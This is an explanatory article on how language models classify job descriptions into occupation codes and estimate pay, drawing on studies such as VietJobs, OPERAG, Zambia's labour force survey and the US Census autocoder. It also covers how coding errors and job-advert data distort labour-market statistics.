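# Language models for job classification and pay estimation in labour-market monitoring and recruitment

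## What are job classification and pay estimation?

Job classification is the work of assigning a job, described in free text, to one category of a fixed list of occupations. Pay estimation is the work of putting a figure on what a job pays. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written instructions, can attempt both from the same few lines. Take an invented advertisement:

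> Accountant for a family building firm in Columbus, Ohio. You will prepare the monthly accounts and file the tax returns. Full-time, three years' experience. Pay negotiable.

Someone who gives this text to a model wants an occupation code and a pay estimate. The code here is 13-2011.00, which stands for "Accountants and Auditors" in O\*NET OnLine's *See All Occupations*, an American list. The pay estimate might be $72,000 a year. Anyone can check the code against the list, but the pay estimate is harder to check because the firm has not stated the pay and may not have decided it yet.

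### Occupation lists and their digits

The main international list is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains. Its current version, ISCO-08, divides all jobs into 10 major groups, then into 43, 130 and 436 narrower ones. Each added digit in a code identifies a narrower group. The accountant in Columbus falls under 2 (professionals), 24 (business and administration professionals), 241 (finance professionals) and 2411 (accountants). The broader groups are useful when information is limited, because a coder who has only the word "teacher" can stop at 23 (teaching professionals) without guessing the kind of school.

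ESCO, the European Commission's list of skills and occupations, adds more detailed levels below those of ISCO. ESCO's *Occupations* lists 3,039 occupations, all at the fifth level or lower. Each maps to exactly one ISCO-08 code, but one ISCO code may cover many ESCO occupations.

The US and Britain have different national lists of occupations, both called the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The US SOC has 867 detailed occupations. O\*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database, splits some of these further, for a total of 1,016, which is why its codes have two extra digits after a point. The British SOC has 412 groups at four digits. After many users complained that this was too coarse, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) added a six-digit level with 1,384 groups, described in *Extended Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) 2020*. Interpreting a SOC code therefore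 requires knowing the country and the edition.

More digits carry more information but give a coder more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the building firm had written only "someone to do our accounts". That could be an accountant (2411) or a bookkeeping clerk (4311), whose codes differ from the first digit. Real descriptions are often this vague. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) uses job histories collected for health research, where people commonly describe a job in two to four words. It cites earlier studies in which agreement between human coders ranged from 42% to 89%. Even the same coder may choose a different code on another day. Apart from the worked examples in a list's official index, no job description comes with one undisputed code. A model's answer is therefore marked correct when it matches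 a human coder's judgement, which another coder might not share, and a score of 100% would partly mean that the model had learned one coder's habits.

### Stated pay and estimated pay

Pay extraction means reading the pay stated in a job advertisement, so there is a correct answer in the text, though a program can still get it wrong. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) describes open-source tools built to read 155 million American job advertisements, and reproduces a real one for a barista in Washington, D.C. The line "Compensation Range: $20.00 - $20.00" appears near the end. A program must find this line and ignore the other numbers, including the 40 pounds that the barista must be able to lift, the 60 hours of paid leave, the 401K pension plan and the company's 32 cafés. It must also work out that $20 is an hourly rate, since the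 line doesn't give a unit.

Pay prediction means estimating an unstated salary from other details about the job or the person. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a typical prompt for this, on American jobs for which employers sought H-1B visas (a work visa for skilled foreigners). Each model received the job title, the SOC code and its title, the city and state, an industry code and the number of positions, and was asked for the yearly salary as a whole number with nothing else. It did not receive the employer's name or the wage that the employer had reported. Because the occupation code is an input, a mistake in classification can carry over into the pay estimate. A single number also doesn't show the user whether the model could as easily have answered $20,000 more.

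Pay estimation is needed because many job advertisements do not state a salary. *ArabJobs* (El-Haj, 2025) gathered 8,546 advertisements from Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, of which only 3,265 stated one. El-Haj used OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate the missing salaries, and native Arabic speakers then checked the fields the model had filled in. The published dataset gives a salary for all 8,546 advertisements, so 5,281 of the salaries, more than three in five, are estimates. An organisation using the dataset could easily average the salary column and believe that the result describes what employers offer. The checkers could spot implausible figures but had no way of knowing what each employer intended to pay.

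Even a stated salary is only advertised pay. The person hired may bargain for more, or settle for less.

### The VietJobs dataset

El-Haj also co-wrote *VietJobs* (Pham Dinh, Nguyen Huy and El-Haj, 2026), which presents a larger collection covering both tasks. The team collected 48,092 Vietnamese job advertisements in July 2025, about 15 million words in all, and tested ten language models on them. They presented the work in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources.

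The recruitment site had sorted its advertisements under 24 overlapping labels, with separate ones for financial analysts and accountants, for instance. Pham Dinh and colleagues merged these into 16 categories of their own, drawing on ISCO, ESCO and O\*NET. The categories resemble industries as much as occupations. "Construction, Architecture & Real Estate", for example, groups architects with estate agents, whom ISCO separates at the first digit. Choosing among 16 such categories is a much coarser task than choosing among ISCO's 436, so accuracies on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

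An unusually high share of the advertisements, 71.5% (34,365), gives a salary range, and the remaining 13,727 list pay as negotiable. The median advertised range is about 10 to 15 million dong a month. Pay predictions can only be checked against advertisements that state pay, but in practice people want estimates for the others. If employers who do not state pay also pay differently, these checks will not show the difference.

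The source of the advertisements matters more. Pham Dinh and colleagues describe collecting them from recruitment platforms, in the plural, but state in their limitations section that all the data came from one, TopCV. The advertisements cover all 34 provinces and municipalities, though most are from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. Still, a sample from one website shows what that website's customers advertise. "Agriculture, Energy & Environment" has just 322 advertisements, under 1% of the total, although farming is still among Vietnam's largest employers. Pham Dinh and colleagues take the small number as a sign of a niche professional market, but it seems more likely that farms seldom recruit on TopCV. The researchers themselves warn that informal work may be missing.

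To build the dataset, two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, read the web pages and sorted their contents into fields such as title, place and salary. The "true" answers used for every score therefore come partly from pay extraction by machine, and the paper gives no error rate for that step.

### Instructions, examples and further training

A zero-shot model gets only instructions. In the VietJobs experiments, the model received the text of an advertisement and a request to pick one of the 16 categories. To estimate pay, it received the job title, contract type, location, country and required experience, and had to answer in millions of dong.

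A few-shot model also gets some solved examples in the prompt. El-Haj's prompts contained three advertisements with known salaries, chosen by country and type of job. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, a 2025 study of American online résumé profiles, applies the same idea to classification. Its model turned a job title and a company name into an eight-digit O\*NET code, and a second step matched the answer to the official list.

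Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples, which changes the model itself. Pham Dinh and colleagues trained their models on 80% of their advertisements, used 10% to adjust the settings and tested the models on the remaining 10%, which were not used in training. Labels are the main expense, and *Unified Semantic Modeling Framework for Large-Scale Job Understanding at LinkedIn* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn avoided much of that cost. The company used GPT-4 to generate practice tasks, with answers and reasons, from more than 100,000 job postings, and trained a much smaller model on them. About 300 examples labelled by people were then enough to adapt the smaller model to two details of nursing jobs, the specialty and the shift.

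Xu and colleagues call their model's performance zero-shot when it handles a detail that was absent from its training data, even though the model has been trained on many job postings. Elsewhere, "zero-shot" usually refers to a general model without such training.

### How to read the scores

Most published results use accuracy or macro F1 for job classification, and root mean square error (RMSE) or R² for pay prediction.

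| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of jobs for which the model returns the right category | 60 right out of 100 gives 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | An F1 score for each category, then the plain average of these | 90 sales jobs and 10 translation jobs, with "sales" as the answer every time, give 0.47 (accuracy: 0.90) |
| RMSE | Square each error, average the squares, take the square root | Errors of 0, 0 and 6 million dong give about 3.5 million |
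| R² | 1 minus the sum of the model's squared errors divided by the same sum for always guessing the average | True pay of 10, 12 and 14 million and estimates of 10, 12 and 20 million give −3.5 |

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of jobs labelled "translation" that are translation jobs, and recall is the share of translation jobs that the model labels "translation". F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 gives each category the same weight, so a model cannot score well by ignoring the rare ones. In VietJobs, always answering "Business, Sales & Customer Service" would give a baseline accuracy of about 0.17 and a baseline macro F1 of about 0.02. The paper's best accuracy is 0.47.

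RMSE is in units of money, so it is easy to interpret but can't be compared across currencies without conversion. Because the errors are squared, large ones get extra weight. In the table's example, two of the three estimates are perfect and the whole score comes from the third. R² has no unit. According to *r2_score*, a page in the documentation of the scikit-learn programming library, a perfect model scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A negative value means that the model's estimates are worse than quoting the average salary every time. Several of the VietJobs models have an R² below zero, and the best result on that dataset is 0.23.

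Answers in the wrong form complicate scoring. Pham Dinh and colleagues count a category outside their list as an error but treat a pay answer they cannot read as invalid, so answers in the wrong form lower a model's classification score but may go unpenalised in pay estimation.

### Three uses of the same output

The harm done by a wrong code or a poor estimate depends on who uses it and for what. Statistical offices and researchers use the output to describe a whole labour market. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* describes a system from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that turns an answer such as "brickie" into 371131, Bricklayer. One state's statisticians reported coding 100,000 records in five minutes, a job that took people weeks. The system is a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of program than a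 language model, and its operators can trace which words led to a code. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* that the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, and its statistical office, Eurostat, have added a language model to the system they use to sort online advertisements by ISCO and ESCO. No one's livelihood depends on a single code in this kind of work. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out in the totals, but consistent ones, such as coding bookkeepers as accountants, do not.

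Job boards use the same output to suggest jobs or pay to a person. LinkedIn shows such details on its job pages, and its search and recommendation systems use occupation as a filter. An advertisement with the wrong code can therefore be missing from the search results of the people it was meant for, and neither they nor the employer will notice. Job seekers can also ask a chatbot for these suggestions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of how models treat matched résumés, collected both salary figures and ranked lists of job titles from the models' answers. People can ignore such advice, but someone given a salary figure may well ask for that amount.

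Employers and recruiters can also use a job code or pay estimate to decide whom to interview, at which grade to hire them and how much to offer. The applicant may never learn that a model was used, and an error that would disappear in a national average can affect that person's job or pay. VietJobs contains job advertisements but no CVs, so a good score on it does not show how a model would treat two applicants for the same job.

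## How do language models classify jobs, and how often are they right?

Language models that assign a four-digit code to every job match the reference answer in roughly 40 to 60% of cases. Accuracy can reach about 94% when a model codes only the easier half of the jobs and people code the rest. These figures come from different systems and data, but much of the gap arises because the higher figure excludes the harder jobs.

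### Retrieving a shortlist and choosing from it

A user could simply ask a chatbot for the code, but it may invent one, and it may not know the rules that separate similar occupations. Pasting the whole official list into the prompt creates another problem, because models tend to give too much weight to items at the start or end of a long text. Langezaal and colleagues built a system called OPERAG that narrows the list first. It uses ISCO-88, an older edition of ISCO with 390 four-digit groups, and works as follows:

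1. The developers split the official index into 523 entries, one for each occupational group, with its definition, tasks, example jobs and coding notes. An embedding model turns each entry into a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The embedding model does the same with the job description and retrieves the 30 entries whose numbers are closest.
3. A language model reads those 30 entries, along with rules that imitate those of expert coders, and picks the five likeliest in order.
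4. The same model chooses one of the five and writes a short reason.
5. Since the model can answer the same prompt differently each time, steps 3 and 4 run five times and the most frequent code wins.

The language model is a compressed version of Qwen3-14B that runs on an ordinary personal computer with a good graphics card. Health researchers can therefore use it without sending participants' answers to an outside company, which confidentiality rules often forbid.

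Langezaal and colleagues tested OPERAG on 36,062 job descriptions from AsiaLymph, a hospital study of lymphoma in East Asia. They compared its accuracy with published results for three older tools on the same data.

| Digits that must be right | OPERAG | Three older tools |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.7% | 43.8–58.1% |
| First two | 64.7% | 37.2–51.4% |
| First three | 55.8% | 22.9–33.3% |
| All four | 42.6% | 17.7–26.0% |

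Older coding tools do much better on descriptions from the same source as their training data, where developers have reported accuracies of 46 to 79%. Much of that accuracy comes from learning one survey's phrasing and one team's coding habits, and doesn't transfer to other data. The older tools in the table were also at a disadvantage because they read only the job title, while OPERAG read the tasks, the employer and the employer's product as well.

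Human coding centres that worked on AsiaLymph agreed with each other in 51 to 56% of cases, and Langezaal and colleagues describe OPERAG as approaching that level. The comparison probably overstates how close OPERAG comes, because its score is its agreement with a settled code. Two centres coded each job, and a third coder settled their disagreements. If the two centres agree on 54 jobs in 100, and the third coder sides with each of them equally often on the other 46, each centre matches the settled code in 54 + 23 = 77 cases, far more than OPERAG's 43. On the other hand, the human coders read the Chinese originals, while OPERAG read English translations, and the reference codes had been converted from Taiwan's national list to ISCO-88.

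In about 12 cases out of 100, the right code is missing from the 30 candidates, so the language model cannot choose it. In about 18 more, it is among the 30 but not on the shortlist of five. The largest group of errors, about 27, occurs at the final choice, when the right code is usually on the shortlist but the model picks another. Using the closest entry from step 2 as the answer would be right 34.5% of the time, so the later reading, reasoning and voting add about eight percentage points.

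Retrieval by similarity is particularly weak on leftover categories. "Administrative associate professionals not elsewhere classified" covers 4.9% of the AsiaLymph jobs, but OPERAG codes only 1.5% of those jobs correctly. The index defines the group mainly by what it excludes, so few job descriptions resemble its entry.

### Models against interviewers in Zambia

Working with Zambia's statistics agency, Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy for this weakness, described in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*. They retrieve 20 candidate codes from ISCO-08 and add the closest "not elsewhere classified" code if it is missing. Their prompt also contains 11 solved examples with explanations, several about Zambian working life.

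The test used 1,000 answers from the 2023 labour force survey. Enumerators, the fieldworkers who interview households, had coded these answers during the survey. Senior officials at the agency then coded them independently, and their codes served as the reference. The enumerators' codes matched the officials' in about 51% of cases, while the seven models' codes matched in 60 to 63%. GPT-4.1 did best, at 62.5%. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, scored within a percentage point of it and cost $1.07 per 1,000 records.

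A lead of about ten points is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But the enumerators whom the models beat were working under poor conditions. They have to code answers while conducting an interview, with a 433-page codebook and a search function that fails on misspelt words. The agency estimates that coding one answer can take up to ten minutes. Enumerators also hear the whole spoken answer but type only a few words of it. If the officials coded from the typed words, as seems likely, an enumerator's correct code could be marked wrong because it relied on a detail from the conversation. The study therefore supports replacing coding in the field, but it doesn't show whether a model can match an expert coder at a desk.

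The Zambian scores also do not show that this system is 20 points better than OPERAG, because the descriptions, the edition of ISCO and the reference coders all differ.

### Training a model on past decisions

Unlike most organisations, the US Census Bureau has a large stock of answers that its own clerks have already coded. Its American Community Survey asks people about their employer, its business, their occupation and their duties, and yields over two million written answers a year. Clerks coded all of them until 2012. The Bureau then introduced a program that looked up phrases in a dictionary and calculated the probability of each code, but about 70% of cases still went to clerks.

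*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which has been in production since late 2025. It is a version of Llama, Meta's open model, fine-tuned mainly on answers that clerks coded in 2024. It outputs a probability for every industry code and every occupation code on the Bureau's lists rather than generating text, so it cannot invent a code. The model processes the answers once for both predictions, so "hospital" as the employer makes healthcare occupations more likely, and "registered nurse" as the occupation makes the healthcare industry more likely.

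The Bureau also tried retrieval. Retrieval needs little training data and can add new job titles without retraining, but it sometimes returned plausible but wrong codes and was poor at fine distinctions. The Bureau's contractors chose the fine-tuned model for production, although it needs many coded examples, takes longer to update and can perform poorly on new occupations.

The share of cases in which the machine codes both industry and occupation rose from 28% to 52%. For occupation alone it rose from 43% to 68%, and for industry alone from 54% to 70%. Clerks now receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year. A run takes around six hours, compared with 20 minutes for the old program.

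About 6% of the codes that the Census model assigns are wrong, which is the highest error rate the Bureau allows its clerks. This is much better than OPERAG's 57%, but the tasks differ. The Census model leaves about half of the cases uncoded, presumably the harder half. It also learned from clerks in the office whose coding standards it must meet, whereas OPERAG could not learn the AsiaLymph coders' habits.

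### What a referral threshold does

The Census model attaches a probability to each code. If the probability is at least 0.82, the code is accepted, and otherwise the case goes to a clerk. The average error rate among accepted codes is about 6%, rather than the 18% expected at the cutoff, because most of them have probabilities well above 0.82.

For every 1,000 descriptions, the machine codes 520, about 31 of them wrongly. Clerks receive the other 480, down from 720 under the old program. If the clerks also make errors in 6% of cases, they add about 29 wrong codes, for a total of 60.

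Beckhusen and colleagues publish the error rate only for this threshold. In the table below, the rows for 0.70 and 0.95 are invented to illustrate what happens when an office changes the threshold.

| Threshold | Coded by machine | Wrong among these | Sent to clerks | Total wrong, if clerks err in 6% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (invented) | 700 | 77 (11%) | 300 | 95 |
| 0.82 (Census) | 520 | 31 (6%) | 480 | 60 |
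| 0.95 (invented) | 300 | 6 (2%) | 700 | 48 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.82 to 0.70 leaves the clerks 180 fewer descriptions to code. The model gets about one in four of these wrong (46 of 180), compared with 11% overall, because they are the descriptions it codes with the lowest confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes only 12 errors and gives the clerks 220 more descriptions to code. The right threshold depends on how much clerks cost and on the consequences of a wrong code, which are different for a national table and for a decision about one applicant. The clerks' 6% error rate is also optimistic in practice, because they get a higher share of difficult cases.

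All this works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that codes with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Calibration is fairly easy to check and correct in a model that outputs a probability for every code, but harder in one that writes its answer as text. Developers can ask such a model how confident it is, or use the probabilities of the words it produced, but Langezaal and colleagues regard both methods as poorly calibrated. For this reason, OPERAG gives no confidence scores and so cannot refer cases yet. Its five votes might serve as a rough substitute, since a 5–0 result ought to be more reliable than 3–2, but the paper does not test this. The paper instead suggests having experts code a small sample of each new dataset, which would give up some of the advantage of a system that needs no coded data.

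Some systems apply a confidence threshold but don't send the jobs that fall below it to a clerk. *STEP* (2026), a study of career paths, uses a commercial classifier to assign ESCO occupations to the jobs in CVs. It accepts the classifier's first choice if the confidence is above 0.45. Otherwise, a language model writes a standardised job title and the classifier is run again on that title, with a threshold of 0.85. Jobs that fail both times are labelled "unknown". If the confidence scores are calibrated, a code accepted at 0.46 is more likely to be wrong than right. That may be tolerable in research on thousands of careers, but a recruiter who reuses the codes would be relying on guesses.

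### Asking the respondent

Both designs so far use the job description as given. A human interviewer can improve on this by asking a follow-up question, and two British projects have a language model do the same in an online survey.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a similar tool called Survey Assist. According to ONS's *Survey Assist*, a public record of the tool from October 2025, it first looks for a direct match between the respondent's answer and an industry code. For example, "primary school" has a direct match, but "school" does not. When there is no match, the tool retrieves candidate codes, much as OPERAG does, and uses Google's Gemini to assess whether more information would help to decide between them. If so, it writes one open and one closed question for the respondent and uses the answers to pick a code. The tool also keeps the code it would have assigned without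 the extra questions, so ONS can measure their effect.

At the time of that record, the tool was still in development. It could code industries but not yet occupations, and ONS gave no accuracy figures. Once it is in use, no clerk will review individual codes and respondents will not see them. ONS plans instead to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of answers already coded by people, to catch any changes when Google updates the model. It also intends to test whether the extra questions make people abandon the survey.

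Survey Assist is meant for the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which still has unresolved problems. *Progress against 2025 recommendations*, a 2026 review by the UK's statistics regulator, OSR, lists the accuracy of self-reported industries and occupations among them. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026) confirm that ONS is not ready to base its labour market statistics on the new survey and say it will probably move to it in 2027.

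SOCbot, an academic system, already codes occupations during interviews. It reads the job title and, if that is not enough for a confident code, asks about tasks, industry or qualifications. *SOCbot* (2026) reports reliability comparable to trained human coders' and concludes that large surveys could use the system. Human reliability is a loose standard, however, because trained coders often disagree with each other.

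Respondents can also take part in coding without a language model. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,195 adults in England chose their own code with a search tool. The success rate was 86.8%, which seems to be the share of people who found a code, whether or not an office coder would have chosen the same one.

### The VietJobs scores

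The scores on the VietJobs advertisements look poor compared with these results, even though the models had only 16 categories to choose from. Pham Dinh and colleagues report the following accuracies for the six models they tested in all three ways.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
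| Ministral-8B | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sailor2-8B | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

All ten models in the study are small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three of the others scored exactly zero in the zero-shot test. Chance alone would give a higher score, so a zero reflects the form of the answers more than knowledge of jobs. At least two of the three kept producing malformed answers, which counted as wrong. Fewer malformed answers probably also explain part of the jump from zero-shot to few-shot, since solved examples show a model what an acceptable answer looks like. SeaLLMs rose from 0.09 to 0.40 when given such examples.

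Every model did worse after fine-tuning on about 38,000 labelled advertisements than with a few examples in its prompt, which is surprising because that much training should help more. Pham Dinh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may not reproduce the flexibility that a model gains from examples in its prompt. The training setup is at least as likely a cause, because it cut each text off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average advertisement has 321 words, so the end of many advertisements may have been left out.

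The labels may also have caused some of the errors. The researchers merged the recruitment site's headings whole, without moving advertisements that employers had filed under the wrong heading. Some jobs also fit two categories equally well. A job selling flats, for example, could belong under "Business, Sales & Customer Service" or "Construction, Architecture & Real Estate". A conventional classifier trained on the same data would have helped to show whether the errors came from the models or the labels, but the researchers left that comparison to future work.

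Nobody seems to have published a rerun of VietJobs with stronger models. The closest is the Zambian study, in which larger models reached 60% or more with 436 categories. The VietJobs scores are therefore weak evidence of what language models can do, and better evidence of how a small free model performs with a short prompt when a job board's labels are taken as correct.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

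Stronger models may not raise the scores much further. The seven models tested in Zambia included a 2024 open model, a cheap model and the most capable ones that OpenAI and Google then sold, yet the best scored less than three points above the worst. Rossow and colleagues conclude that these scores are the highest possible on their data, even for a more intelligent model.

The main reason the team gives is that some descriptions are too vague to point to a single code. One answer about the employer's business, "Retail Sale of Meat Products", could fit either the industry code for specialised food shops or the one for general stores that mostly sell food. Enumerators, officials and models were all inconsistent in choosing between the two codes for such answers. The team also found cases in which the model's code was better than the official's. Even a perfect model would lose marks in both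 kinds of case, because models are scored against the officials' codes.

The argument is broadly convincing, but the exact ceiling is less certain. All seven models received the same prompt and the same 20 candidate codes, so none could find the right code if it was missing from the list. A better retrieval step might still add a few points.

A German study, *Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026), separates these influences more carefully. It reports 119 experiments on survey answers, which varied the models, the prompts and the text describing each occupation. The choice of that text alone changed classification accuracy by 11 to 21 points, but how respondents described their work mattered more than any choice of model or design. About three quarters of the variation was between answers (intraclass correlation 0.76), with some answers easy for almost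 every system and others too hard for almost all of them.

OPERAG codes 95.1% of primary school teachers correctly, because few other jobs sound like theirs, but only 2.3% of bookkeepers. It codes more than half of bookkeepers as accounting and bookkeeping clerks, and another fifth as accountants. ISCO-88 distinguishes these groups by skill level, which people seldom mention when they describe their job. Accuracy is also 2.3% for company directors, because their code depends on the size of the company. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked up some of the companies online, so the reference codes may rest on facts that weren't in the job descriptions.

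Follow-up questions can supply missing facts, which is the best argument for Survey Assist and SOCbot, but they don't help when a person's work doesn't fit one category. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes respondents who combined contract work, gig platforms, informal jobs and caring for relatives, and who often could not find a category for their situation. Some did not think of certain paid activities as jobs. Rossow and colleagues raise the same problem in Zambia, where many people do several kinds of work at once but the survey records only one code.

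### Where models go wrong

Some errors are unrelated to the ceiling, because a well-informed person would avoid them. For example, OPERAG never correctly assigned 55 of the less common occupation codes, so its F1 score for each was zero. This barely lowers its average accuracy, because few people hold those jobs.

Models also lack local knowledge. In early tests, Rossow and colleagues found that models often classified a Zambian who sold chicken as an employee of a fast-food chain, when street selling was far more likely. One model seemed not to recognise cassava. Most misclassified a brewer of *kachasu*, because the right code depends on knowing that it is a distilled drink and that it is illegal, so nobody sells it openly in a market. The researchers added these cases to the prompt as solved examples, which deals with *kachasu* but not with other local products that the model does not recognise.

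New occupations are even harder to classify, because the right code may not exist. *Noise is Signal* (2026) looked for emerging jobs in online advertisements and found a group of 118 advertisements for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. In June 2026, O\*NET had no code for them. The nearest was "Computer Occupations, All Other", whose listed skills had little in common with those in the advertisements. The same was true of 87 advertisements for AI safety researchers. A model that must choose from the list will put such jobs into a leftover category or a wrong one, and this won't lower its accuracy score if the human coders had to do the same.

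At other times, the model assigns a more specific code than the job description supports. The AsiaLymph coders coded many farmers only to the three-digit level, as 6110 (crop growers in general). OPERAG assigned the same code in only 3.9% of these cases. In nearly half, it assigned 6111 (field crop and vegetable growers), which is more precise but often a guess.

Small changes in wording also matter. Writing the same job in capital letters instead of lower case can change which codes an embedding model retrieves. Kononykhina and colleagues found that models differed in how being told to play a certain role affected them and in how readily they gave no answer. A prompt that works well with one model therefore needs to be tested again before an office uses it with another.

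The reasons that models give for their codes can mislead coders. OPERAG writes a short justification for each choice, which a coder might take for an account of how the system reached the code. Langezaal and colleagues warn that the justification is also generated text, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer and can contain convincing mistakes. They worry most about inexperienced coders, who could accept a wrong code because the argument for it reads well. In their earlier work with a conventional classifier, they showed experts suggested codes with a confidence score for each. This reduced the experts' workload by 37.5% without lowering the quality of the coding.

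## What does labour-market monitoring gain, and how do errors distort it?

Automatic classification lets statisticians track far more jobs, in finer detail, than surveys can. Large datasets can give false confidence, however, because classifying more advertisements does not remove a model's consistent errors. These errors can hide much of an occupation's growth or show growth that never happened.

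### Three projects and what they found

Evidence of labour shortages usually comes from surveys that ask employers whether they have trouble hiring, so it depends on each employer's perception. In June 2026, Cedefop published the first results of an alternative based on about 134 million online job advertisements from all 27 EU countries. Cedefop and Eurostat gathered the advertisements between 2021 and 2024 and classified them by four-digit ISCO code.

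The researchers measured signs that employers were struggling to recruit for each occupation in each country: a rising share of advertisements, advertisements that stayed online longer, growing demand for digital skills, and recruitment in foreign languages or across borders. They gave each of 308 occupations a single EU-wide score. The 25 highest-scoring occupations included nursing associates, home-based care workers, ambulance workers, vocational teachers and several kinds of driver. Occupations linked to vocational training scored higher on average than the rest.

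Cedefop's scores cover 308 occupations in 27 countries, which few surveys could do. The gain in speed is less obvious so far, because scores for a period that ended in 2024 appeared in mid-2026. Cedefop calls the work exploratory and had not yet published its validation, so it is unclear whether a high score gives earlier warning than employers' own reports.

The American project improves on O\*NET, which describes each occupation's tasks from an average of 71 survey responses, collected at a single point in time and seldom updated. Meisenbacher and colleagues instead took their 155 million advertisements from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit network run by an employers' association and the state workforce agencies. They built monthly totals by occupation, industry and state for 2015 to 2025. These show, for instance, that hygiene and staff scheduling took up a larger share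 of cooks' main tasks between 2020 and 2022. The team has promised to release the totals when the paper is published.

One of the largest trends in the data may partly reflect a change in how employers word advertisements. The task "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" grew from 0.6% of tasks in 2015 to 6.0% in 2025, which the team presents as a rise in project-based work. But the tool also assigned this task to the paper's example advertisement, which is for a barista, a job with no project personnel. One bad match proves little, but the team also says the trend needs deeper investigation.

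Surveys also seldom record every job a person has held. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* used profiles from Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, to follow 228,710 American graduates through the first five years of their careers. About 54% moved to a higher-paid position, and changing occupation within the same firm was most strongly associated with moving up. Other things being equal, women's odds of moving up were about 14% lower than men's, and Black graduates' odds were about 7% lower than white graduates'. Women also gained less from each type of job change. According to the abstract, so did Black graduates, but the paper's estimates show no significant difference in their gains.

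"Pay" in this study is the average for the occupation in that state, so a man and a woman in the same occupation and state are recorded as earning the same even if she earns less. The result also depends heavily on the occupation codes, because a wrong code in the first or fifth year can make a sideways move look like a promotion. A hand check found only 63% of Lightcast's codes correct, so the researchers replaced them with codes from GPT-3.5. Paid raters, who often disagreed with each other, judged 72% of the new codes correct, compared with 65% of the old ones. If errors in the two years were independent, both codes would be right for only 52% of people (0.72 × 0.72). The real figure is probably higher, since someone who keeps the same job title usually keeps the same code, right or wrong.

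### Why advertisements are not jobs

Even if every job advertisement were coded correctly, the data would cover only the jobs that employers advertise online. Cedefop scored an occupation only if it had at least 50 advertisements in 2023–24 in more than half of the member states. Of ISCO's 92 professional occupations, 81 qualified, but only 19 of the 33 elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, did. Only 2 of the 18 agricultural occupations qualified, so a shortage of farm workers could go unnoticed.

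In the 2024 NLx data, the correlation between share of advertisements and share of employment was 0.54 across occupational groups and 0.61 across industries, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Management and computing jobs are over-represented in the advertisements, while construction, manufacturing, hotels and restaurants are under-represented. Some mismatch is natural, because occupations with high turnover need more advertisements per job. But the over-representation of managers has grown over the years, so a rising share of management advertisements doesn't necessarily mean a rising share of management jobs.

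Informal work is seldom advertised, and neither project estimates how much of it is missing from its data. Collecting more advertisements would not fill this gap; counting Zambia's street sellers, for example, requires a household survey.

Duplicates distort totals in the other direction, by inflating them. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 University of Virginia comparison of NLx with the commercial database of Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast. In one region, Burning Glass had 24% more advertisements, but 29% of them were duplicates, compared with 6% in NLx. Burning Glass therefore probably had fewer distinct advertisements than NLx, about 88 for every 94.

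An advertisement can also stay online after its vacancy has closed, or represent many vacancies. A quarter of NLx postings stay online for more than 90 days and a tenth for more than 180, and 20 postings have been online for all 16 years of the data. Employers often use such "evergreen" postings to fill the same kind of job repeatedly. Cedefop treats long duration as one of its signs of shortage, so a warehouse that permanently advertises for packers could be mistaken for one that can't find any.

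Some job advertisements have no real vacancy behind them. The hiring platform Greenhouse classed about 19% of online postings as "ghost jobs" in the second quarter of 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake "Ghost Jobs"* (2026). JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026) cites an analysis of 270,000 interview reviews by Hunter Ng, who put the share as high as 21%. Entrepreneur reports a vendor's figure of 27.4% for American listings on LinkedIn.

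These figures are hard to compare because the definitions differ. The Congressional Research Service's definition, which Entrepreneur quotes, includes jobs that employers do not plan to fill immediately. Greenhouse's earlier figures count postings that were never filled, but some of those employers may have tried to hire and failed. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, reports that the data do not necessarily show more employers advertising without intending to hire. One in five is therefore a reasonable estimate of advertisements that lead to no hire, but probably too high for advertisements that were never meant to lead to one. If the share stayed constant, it would inflate totals without affecting trends. A rising share would distort trends, and a share that differed between occupations would distort comparisons between them.

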